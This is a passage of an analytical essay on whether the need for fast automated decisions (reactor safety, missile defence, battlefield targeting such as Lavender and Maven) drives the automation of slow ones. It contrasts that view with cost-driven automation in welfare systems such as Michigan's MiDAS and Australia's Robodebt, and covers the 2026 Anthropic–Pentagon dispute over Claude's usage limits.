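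NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that a growing number of plant owners were meanwhile relying on operators in place of automatic systems, or changing the time that operators had to act. At the Salem plant, a new procedure assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency cooling to another water supply after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could do this in the most demanding case. At Prairie Island, an emergency water intake proved inadequate when the river was low, so the owner planned for operators to shut off non-essential cooling after an earthquake. The NRC penalised the owner for making the change without approval. These cases suggest that owners may give people too little time when that is easier than changing the equipment.

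Newer reactors can go much longer without operator action. What is Nuclear's *EPRI ALWR* lists an industry requirement that reactors with passive safety systems need no manual action for at least 72 hours, compared with the usual 30 minutes. GE Vernova's *ESBWR Passive Safety*, a manufacturer's brochure, gives more than seven days for one design. That reactor is cooled by gravity and natural circulation, so the longer period doesn't mean that a computer is making decisions that people have time to make. Operators who can safely do nothing for three days also have far more time to think than those who have 30 minutes.

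Evidence from Sweden suggests that some engineers deliberately keep slower work manual. Lackman (2011) describes a visit to one nuclear plant in *Utredning och kartläggning av tillfällen då människan räddat och förbättrat en situation*, a report for the Swedish regulator on occasions when people made up for failed automation. The plant's safety functions were almost all automatic, and staff felt that official demands for automation were increasing. In ordinary operation, however, they avoided unnecessary automation because they feared that operators would become passive and lose track of the process. They had automated the start of a turbine, which overloads operators with steps and information, but left other start-up sequences manual although they could have automated them.

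One plant is a small sample, but another of Lackman's cases shows why its staff might be cautious. At a Swiss plant in 1996, an operator stopped an automatic restart after realising that it would cut off the reactor's power supply. Emergency generators would probably have prevented an accident, but only someone who understood the sequence could have foreseen the problem.

### Deciding beforehand

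Commanders can also give advance authorisation in a detailed document. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous weapon. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the weapon in exercises and in simulations slow enough for people to follow each decision. They would then specify, with expert advice, what the weapon may and may not do, and they would be responsible for the results.

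Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail to achieve what matters to patients, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and nobody can plan for every combination of illness and treatment. War is similarly hard to predict. Devitt replies that commanders can restrict a machine to a few functions whose results they find acceptable, and that the machine will not reconsider the agreement.

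But advance authorisation doesn't by itself confine machines to fast decisions. Devitt also recommends directives for very slow operations, such as long-range undersea surveillance, where so little happens that people stop paying attention. The simulations there would run faster than real time. In March, a dam engineer could likewise authorise every gate opening until June. Somebody would still be responsible for the openings, but only a separate rule about time would stop the computer from making decisions that people had time to make.

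Israel's civil defence alerts are a working example of a fast decision that people authorise in advance. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds with no person involved, because people wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. These alerts suit advance authorisation better than most military decisions do, because the same kind of event has happened many times and a false alarm does much less harm than a missile fired at an airliner.

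### Who decides that events have sped up

Another option is adjustable automation, in which the machine's share of the decisions rises and falls with the pace of events. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, has described its control system this way, and pilots and air traffic controllers divide the time before a possible collision similarly. At the dam, the engineer, who needs 40 minutes to act, would control the gates unless a flood was closer than that, in which case the computer would take over.

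Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they liken this arrangement to a slider and ask who moves it. If a person has to decide that events have sped up, the decision takes time, and a flood may arrive before the engineer notices how fast it is coming. If the computer decides, it sets the extent of its own authority. An enemy might also learn what moves the slider and exploit that knowledge.

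They propose writing the rules in advance and practising them. This could work at the dam, where the engineer can set the threshold at 40 minutes and have an upstream gauge measure it. The computer then applies a test that she chose. She also needs a rule for taking control back, or the computer could take over during a flash flood in April and still be in control during the snowmelt.

Fixed rules are harder to write for missile defence than for reactor faults such as a leaking pipe, because an enemy may deliberately imitate an attack and space debris can look like a launch. The threshold for handing over control also matters. A commander who fears reacting too late has reason to hand over control an hour before it is necessary, and the machine then makes decisions that people had time to make. The 30-minute reactor rule reflects some of the same caution, but regulators have published the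 figure, and nobody can raise it during an accident.

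## The view that competition makes slow decisions urgent, tested on target selection

Reactor operators have the same amount of time to deal with a leaking pipe however quickly they learn to respond, so a regulator can write 30 minutes into a rule. In war, the enemy tries to shorten the time available. People who hold the third view conclude that slow military decisions will have to speed up. They argue that if one side plans attacks and picks targets in minutes, the other cannot take days, and eventually neither side can wait for people to decide.

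If competition does make slow decisions urgent, then some decisions that seem to leave people enough time no longer do, and the speed argument correctly applies to them. For target selection, the evidence has to show whether an enemy shortened the time or commanders did, by asking for more targets than their staff could check.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Orienting means using training and experience to make sense of what one sees. The side that completes the cycle faster acts again before its opponent has finished responding to the last move, so the opponent keeps making decisions about a situation that no longer exists. Boyd developed the idea from dogfights but applied it to whole campaigns.

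Suppose an artillery battery needs 15 minutes to find enemy guns, check the location, get approval and fire. The enemy guns usually stay in place for 20 minutes, so people can make the decision. The enemy then learns to locate the battery and shell it within 6 minutes. Now

**time available = how long the target stays, or how long until the enemy strikes, whichever is shorter.**

The time available has fallen from 20 minutes to 6, although the battery has changed nothing. If the battery automates its search and fires within 4 minutes, the enemy has the same reason to automate. Both sides can arrive at automation without a precedent from missile defence.

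John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, took the idea furthest. In their 2017 article *On Hyperwar*, as C4ISRNET (2017) reported, they imagined swarms of weapons that sense, decide and manoeuvre without people, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Elsewhere they wrote that the main result would be minimal human decision-making in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war". In a talk that NSI summarised, Allen said hyperwar might reduce the time for Boyd's whole cycle to nearly zero.

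That is plausible for two drone swarms fighting each other, but "the vast majority of processes" includes much slower work. A supply ship still needs weeks to cross an ocean, so an officer can take a day to decide where to send it, even if the drones at the far end are fast. Hyperwar was also a forecast, and Husain's company sold the kind of technology it called for. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) recommends that the United States adopt safer and more explainable AI to keep its advantage, so the two have not argued for speed regardless of the risks.

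### Machines that decide faster but worse

Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, asked how the United States would respond if a rival fielded machines that made faster decisions, even bad ones. At the time, he assured people that for decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop" (Perlongo, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*, 2016). Three years later he was less certain, and asked at what point, at machine speed, "is the human an impediment?" (Hot Air, *Coming soon to a battlefield*, 2019). The Hot Air article also describes a very fast recognition system that identified only 58% of objects correctly.

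The answer to Work's question depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose people take 10 minutes over each target and are right 95% of the time, while a machine takes 1 minute and is right 70% of the time. In 10 minutes the machine makes 7 correct decisions and 3 wrong ones. The people make one decision, which counts on average as 0.95 correct and 0.05 wrong. If each correct decision gains *g* and each wrong one costs *c*, the machine does better when

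**7g − 3c > 0.95g − 0.05c, or c < 2.05g.**

By this calculation, the faster but less accurate machine wins as long as a mistake does less than about twice as much harm as a correct decision does good. That may be true when the mistake is a shell wasted on an empty field, but it is unlikely to be true when the machine kills a family or fires on its own side's troops. The calculation also assumes that there are always more targets to hit. If there are only two, the machine's speed soon stops making up for its errors.

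Peter Roberts of the British defence think tank RUSI made the same point. RUSI's *Autonomous weapons* quotes him as expecting AI systems to make bad decisions too, "just faster".

An army may also care less than its opponent about mistakes. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, told an interviewer quoted by the Lifeboat Foundation that adversaries who worry less about killing innocent people can decide more quickly. In the inequality above, they put a lower value on *c*. A more careful army must then accept being slower, lower its standards, or find a way to be both fast and accurate. A recent version of the argument, in The Cipher Brief, is that if adversaries let machines complete the whole cycle without approval, they will act orders of magnitude faster, and human review will become both a safeguard and a disadvantage. This argument is conditional, so it needs evidence that a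 rival has actually removed approval.

### Fleeting targets and planned lists

Armed forces already distinguish targets by how much time there is to decide. In what the US military calls dynamic targeting, a target appears during the battle and may soon be gone, such as a truck that fires a rocket and drives away. In deliberate targeting, staff study a target such as a bridge, a headquarters or a named person and put it on a list, often days or weeks before an attack.

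Competition explains automation much better for the truck than for the bridge. A planned target can become urgent, for example when a commander on the list is about to leave a building, but only the timing of the strike is urgent. The army could have decided the week before that he was a commander and a lawful target. A system that builds the list is therefore doing work that isn't urgent, even if other parts of the army then act on the list quickly.

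### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army uses a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the army, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 in a day, about half of which the army attacked. The Guardian reported that the system addressed an old problem, because the air force had run out of targets during earlier operations in Gaza. That shortage doesn't show that the army had too little time to decide on each target.

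Lavender reportedly suggests people as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be up to 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list.

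The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal definition. If that is accurate, Lavender has no automated authority. Even in Abraham's account, an officer approved each strike, so a human was formally in the loop.

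Abraham's account contains strong evidence that the army came to decide on each name in 20 seconds because it had made its target list much longer, not because Hamas forced it to. Before the war, the officers said, the army had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and staff examined each case by hand. After Hamas's attack on 7 October, the army extended the practice to every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior. One officer described constant pressure from superiors to supply more targets.

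Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes 18,500 hours, or under three weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. A more serious review would take longer, and Arabic-speaking analysts are scarce in a war. But extra staff would have helped, which suggests that the problem was the number of names.

A defender of the army could reply that a three-week delay would lead to deaths, because a militant who is missing from the list today may kill a soldier tomorrow. That is a reason to work quickly and start with the most dangerous people, but the need to save days doesn't justify a review that reportedly lasted seconds.

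### Maven and a thousand targets an hour

According to Belfer Center research, the US military founded Project Maven in April 2017 to speed up its use of machine learning. The project was first used to find objects in drone video. The later Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar and other sources, and helps staff select targets and match them with weapons.

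*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises. It found that about 20 people could do work comparable to that of a targeting cell of around 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 sound decisions about targets in an hour, including decisions to reject them. Bloomberg reported the same year that one targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

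| | Targets per hour | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One officer without Maven | 30 | 2 minutes |
| One officer with Maven | up to 80 | 45 seconds |
| The corps's goal, if 20 people share the work equally | 1,000 | 72 seconds each |

The competition view is stronger here than in Gaza. The corps is preparing to fight a large army with thousands of vehicles, many of which would have moved within the hour and some of which would be about to fire, so the enemy's movements and attacks would set the deadline for many of the targets. But the corps, not an enemy, set the figure of 1,000, and nobody was shooting back in the exercises. The corps may well need Maven at that speed one day, but the exercises don't show that it will.

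The officer could also choose how to use the 75 seconds that Maven saved on each target. With still only 30 targets to approve an hour, the officer could have spent that time on further checks, just as a cockpit collision warning lets a pilot react fast enough to stay in charge. Instead, the officer used all the saved time to approve more targets, reaching 80 an hour.

### What is known about AI in the Iran war

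Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military acknowledged using such tools during the 2026 war with Iran and said that people make the final calls. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* explains that AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of the judgement into the system while a person keeps the formal decision, so that assurance establishes less than it seems to. The military's confirmation doesn't include how long officers spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected, which one would need to know to tell how much the person decides.

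The confirmation also doesn't show that Iran's actions left little time to select targets. Some targets in such a war are fleeting, such as missile launchers on trucks. Others, such as air bases and factories, don't move, and the side that opens an attack chooses the date, so it can spend weeks preparing that part of the target list. The case is therefore evidence that AI has become part of how the United States fights, but not yet evidence of why.

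Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) argues that AI has so far changed modern armies more through acceleration than through autonomy. Commanders and politicians keep their formal authority over force, but they exercise it over recommendations that a system has already filtered and ranked. All three cases fit this argument. No government in these cases has said that a machine chose and attacked a planned target on its own, but each person had more decisions to make and less time for each one.

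### Races in speed

Many critics agree that competition pushes armies to go faster, but object that this leaves everyone worse off. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that each army has a sensible reason to speed up, but its rivals then do the same and the advantage disappears. Both sides then face a faster war that people are less able to control or end. Michael Horowitz argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that fear of losing quickly could tempt a state to strike first in a crisis. Machines could also escalate by accident. For example, if two opposing patrol drones are each programmed to fire when the other behaves aggressively, and each classes the other's evasive turn as aggression, they could exchange fire before either government knows they have met.

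The usual reply is that restraint works only if both sides practise it. A government that requires human approval of targets may lose battles to a rival that doesn't, and it cannot easily check what the rival has done. Inspectors can count missiles, but a weapon that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and an army can switch between the two with a software update. This is a serious obstacle to a treaty, and it also lets a government justify automating on the mere suspicion that its rival has.

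An army can also respond to a faster enemy without automating its decisions. It can spread out its forces, protect its headquarters, use decoys and keep enough in reserve to survive a first blow. Each of these gives it more time to decide. They cost money and won't save a ship from a missile that is already close, but they mean that a faster enemy doesn't always force an army to leave the decision to a machine. Horowitz also points out that commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons they can't predict, since a weapon that attacks the wrong thing may lose the battle.

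### The duty to verify

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law that binds all states.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the time available. The duty therefore requires less when the target is a rocket launcher about to fire than when it is a person whose name has been on a list for a month. This is close to the inequality behind the speed argument, and it gives lawyers a way to resist the competition view where the target can wait. An army that could have checked for an hour can't justify checking for only 20 seconds by pointing to the enemy's general speed.

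Supporters of automation can answer that the software itself verifies targets. A system that compares a dozen sources may make fewer mistakes than a tired officer with a map. If so, that would be a good reason to use it even when officers have time to decide. But this argument rests on accuracy, not speed, so an army that makes it should be able to produce error rates.

If 20 analysts have 1,000 targets, they can't check each one at length. But it would be odd if commanders could reduce the care they owe each person simply by ordering more attacks. That suggests an army without the staff to verify 1,000 targets should attack fewer, unless the enemy's actions mean that it can't wait.

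### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits, and a dispute in 2026 tested one set by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic's terms always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it, so it was technically possible for the military to break the terms.

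In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports how Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described the negotiations on a podcast. He said he first raised the case of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and Anthropic offered an exception. He then raised a drone swarm, and it offered another. Michael decided that "exceptions doesn't work", because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years, and the Pentagon insisted on a general permission.

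Of the people in these cases, Michael came closest to using a speed argument as the first step towards wider authority. The missile and the swarm are both too fast for people, but "all lawful uses" has no time limit, so it would also cover an autonomous weapon that had six hours to find its target. Michael did not claim that the slower uses were urgent, though. He justified asking for all lawful uses by arguing that a list of exceptions would always be out of date, and he also wanted to keep up with rivals such as China. He said that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk, so it might not use everything a supplier permitted. The episode shows that wider permission was requested, but it does not show that any machine received it.

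The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic said on missile defence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official says Michael asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defence. Michael repeated the Pentagon's version in a court declaration. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

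On either version, Anthropic objected to the premise that a machine acting in time does better than a person. It wasn't defending the principle that machines must never fire by themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the best AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Exceptions for missile defence are consistent with this objection, because an error there is less likely to kill a civilian. They also resemble the narrow, written exceptions that Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on.

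On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or use a law on defence production to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which was by then part of classified systems used in the Iran war.

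Supporters of the government object to the power a supplier would have. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials answer to voters and companies don't. That is a reasonable point about who should set the limit, but it isn't an argument against the limit itself. Some critics of the Pentagon share the point. Albergotti cites an argument in the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should write such rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive in private talks.

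The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept negotiating a contract after applying the label. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May two of the judges stressed how unpredictable such models are, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives for keeping them out of autonomous weapons.

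On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

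Anthropic has so far kept the limit, giving up military business to do so. But the limit does not bind the military, because Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael. The military's remaining limits are the law and the Pentagon's own policies, such as its directive on autonomous weapons. A win in court would not change that, because Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, also noted that the Pentagon is free to choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

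## The view that cost and volume, not speed, automate slow decisions

A benefit office can usually take days or weeks over a claim, and it has no enemy that gains by deciding faster. Some offices have automated the review of payments they made years earlier. People who hold the fourth view conclude that saving some staff time on each of several hundred thousand cases is enough reason for organisations to automate slow decisions, without any argument about speed. If they are right, strictly limiting speed arguments would do little for the people whose claims these offices decide.

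The order of events supports this view. American lenders began to buy credit-scoring formulas in the late 1950s, and the Dutch government started to mechanise student grants in the mid-1960s. Navies didn't install automatic anti-missile guns until the 1970s, so those guns can't have been the precedent for either. Protective relays on power lines are older, but a grants office seems very unlikely to have used them as a model.

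### From officials to systems

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions about Dutch student grants passed from people to computers in three stages. At first, "street-level" officials knew many of the students and had wide discretion. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Officials could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

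In the second stage, officials worked through a screen. The first computers only stored records and printed decisions, but by the early 1980s officials, though still formally responsible, could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. In the third stage, which was under way when Bovens and Zouridis wrote, students enter their own data and the remaining staff maintain the system.

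Dutch speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why someone had been speeding. Under the new system a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends a fixed fine. The camera has to be fast, but the computer could send the fine weeks later.

Bovens and Zouridis attribute these changes to the number of cases, centralised offices with economies of scale, laws written as if-then rules, and managers who wanted efficiency. None of these causes involves a deadline. They also observe that automating one step forces an office to standardise the step before it, which makes that step easier to automate. This resembles the cheap next steps that Volokh describes, except that here automation began with a decision that was already slow.

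Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits as well as drawbacks in the result. A computer can't look out of the window to see who has a car, and they cited research in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. But discretion had moved to the designers who turned the law into rules, and a court rejected their version of the rule on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large offices that apply legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it extends to work such as teaching or nursing.

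### Credit scoring

A credit score uses a person's records to predict how likely they are to repay. A lender can set a cut-off score and have a computer accept applicants above it and refuse those below, without a loan officer. The mathematician Lyn Thomas wrote in a 2000 survey of the field that so many people applied for credit cards in the late 1960s that banks had to automate lending decisions because of cost and staffing. Banks then found that credit scores also predicted defaults better than their staff did.

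The scores depend on records that are often wrong. In a study of about 1,000 American consumers published in 2013, the Federal Trade Commission found that about a quarter identified a potentially important error in a credit report. Correcting the errors moved about 5% of the consumers into a better risk category. Lenders have still kept credit scoring, and it is the best evidence that cost and accuracy can sustain automation for decades. A few days' wait for a credit card rarely does any harm, though an applicant may like an instant answer.

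### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The state was short of money after the recession. It wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In 2011, Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* reported an official estimate that missed overpayments and fraud cost $260 million. The agency wanted to automate as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to the appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw).

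In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what MiDAS did on its own. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. It issued a finding of deliberate fraud against anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, and against anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they also wrote that the mistake was innocent. It then sent the notices, added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and started collecting from tax refunds and wages. A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision.

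Michigan's unemployment agency had plenty of time to decide whether people had committed fraud. MiDAS, its automated system, reviewed claims from the previous six years. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and she didn't answer the questionnaire. More than a year later, the agency issued its finding and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. In 2023 an appeals court ruled the agency's supervisors immune, partly because Cahoo and the other remaining plaintiffs had months or years, and several chances to appeal, before the state took any money.

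The error figures vary with the cases reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of the cases the state had rechecked, a subset of the 53,633 it had flagged. A document on the Maryland General Assembly website puts the error rate at 85% for 40,195 cases decided by algorithm alone. That would mean about 34,000 false findings, but GovTech reported that the agency acknowledged only about 20,000 from the period without human backup.

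The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which people had played some part. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for those the agency had rechecked that year. Human involvement may have helped, but the two groups of cases may also have differed. Nearly half is still a terrible rate, and one likely reason is that the staff applied the same rules as the computer.

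Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many of the agency's staff, and that its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. In 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Computers in most states still flag suspicious claims, but federal guidance now requires a person to review them before a state makes a finding.

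### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the royal commission's report on the scheme. The government expected the package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the expected saving depended on removing staff from the process. Letters to recipients left out the compliance team's telephone number so that people would have to respond online.

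The system compared the income people declared each fortnight with what their employers reported to the tax office. If someone didn't explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer gave. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly declared no income for the other half. If her employer reported A$26,000 for the whole year, the system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and could raise a debt for benefits she had been entitled to.

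The commission's report doesn't give a single error rate. In January 2017 the department's figures showed that 76% of people in the online scheme, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging, which could not by itself prove that anyone owed money. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices and that the debts are known to have contributed to the suicides of two young men.

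Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. The scheme sent out 20,000 notices a week. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken officials 43 years to review at their old rate. But the commission thought that the files officials had already checked probably accounted for most of the money. Some of the remaining debts may have been too small to cover the cost of recovering them, though the commission said that nobody knows how many. Automation replaced people who made slow decisions, but it also led the government to make hundreds of thousands of decisions that it would otherwise not have made.

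The cost argument explains why the government adopted Robodebt better than it explains why the government kept it. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, and it became clear that savings would fall short of the forecast. Yet ministers defended the scheme for almost three years after its errors became public in late 2016. It ended in November 2019, when the government was about to lose a court case. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

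The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent law on automated decisions in government and a body to audit them. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. On the cost view, one of those causes is budgeting for the savings from removing staff before anyone has checked the automated decisions.

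### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to them. In 2013, after reports of organised benefit fraud caused a political scandal, it began using a model that scored applications for risk, so staff could focus on the most suspicious. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score.

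The model selected whom to investigate, and officials decided whether to stop or reclaim the money, so less of the decision was automated than with MiDAS. Much of the harm came from the officials' own rules, which could require parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned that strict reading of the rules in 2019. The tax authority has no published error rate for the model, but the government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality.

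### Whether a backlog is a speed argument

Supporters of the view that speed arguments open the way could reply that "backlog" and "efficiency" are speed arguments under another name. An office that needs 43 years to review its files is surely too slow. But this confuses the time for one case with the time for all of them:

**time to clear a backlog = number of cases × time per case ÷ number of staff.**

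Hiring more staff clears a backlog sooner but doesn't shorten the time each case takes. With 43 times as many reviewers, Australia could have checked every Robodebt file by hand within a year. It automated the checks because it didn't want to pay that many people.

The reply is stronger when a queue grows faster than an office can hire. If a recession triples the number of unemployment claims in a month, the office can't train enough examiners before people run out of rent money. Volume then creates a real shortage of time, which would justify letting a computer approve payments provisionally, since waiting harms the claimant. It wouldn't justify letting a computer accuse people of fraud over payments from six years earlier, as Michigan and Australia did, because the state can wait for a person to check.

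It is easier to test whether "efficiency" means speed or savings. If an office would still want a cheaper system that took three days on a case an examiner could decide in an hour, it values savings more than speed. MiDAS passes this test in Cahoo's case, where more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding.

### What the two views predict

The views that speed opens the way and that cost drives automation agree on some points. Both imply that equipment bought for one purpose is cheap to use for another. They differ on the following:

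| | If speed arguments open the way | If cost and volume drive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who automates slow decisions first | Organisations that already automated urgent ones | Organisations with many cases and simple rules |
| Reasons given at the time | Emergencies, or the success of emergency systems | Savings, staff numbers and backlogs |
| What would restrain the spread | A strict definition of "urgent" | More money for staff, or a higher price for errors |

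The benefit offices and lenders fit the right-hand column on the first two rows, but their support on the third is weaker. Australia stopped when it was about to lose in court, whereas Michigan stopped after public criticism, years before it paid the $20 million settlement. None of the offices or lenders started with an emergency system, so their cases can't show what happens in an organisation that makes both fast and slow decisions, such as an army or a power company. They show that slow decisions can be automated without a speed argument, but not whether a speed argument would have made it easier.

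### One hour to remove terrorist content

The European Union's rules on terrorist content online are a better test, because lawmakers did use a speed argument. Since June 2022, a website that hosts users' posts has had to remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order from a national authority. The European Commission argued in 2018 that such content usually does most of its harm in the first hour after it appears.

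Pressure for speed did encourage automation, some of it before the law existed. In September 2017 the leaders of Britain, France and Italy asked technology companies to remove terrorist material within one to two hours. Two months later Facebook said that it was finding 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed before any user reported it, mainly with automated tools. The companies also had reason to automate because they could not afford enough employees to watch everything people upload.

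The one-hour orders require less automation than one might expect. An official has already decided that the post is illegal, so an employee on duty can delete it in a minute. National authorities reported at least 349 orders up to the end of 2023, or about four a week across the EU. A small website with no night staff might still need a computer to comply. But the law doesn't oblige companies to use automated tools, and it requires safeguards such as human checks if they do.

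Automated removal also covers much other speech, but it began before the terrorism rule. YouTube started matching uploads against copyrighted material in 2007, and Microsoft introduced a tool for recognising known images of child abuse in 2009. The short deadline has spread less easily. In 2020 the French parliament passed a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hate speech and one hour to remove terrorist content and child abuse images that the authorities had reported. France's Constitutional Council struck down both deadlines as a disproportionate restriction on free expression. The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022 to cover illegal content in general, sets no deadline in hours. It allows platforms to remove posts automatically, but a person must be involved in the slower decision about whether to restore a post after a user complains, much as the self-limiting view would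 predict.

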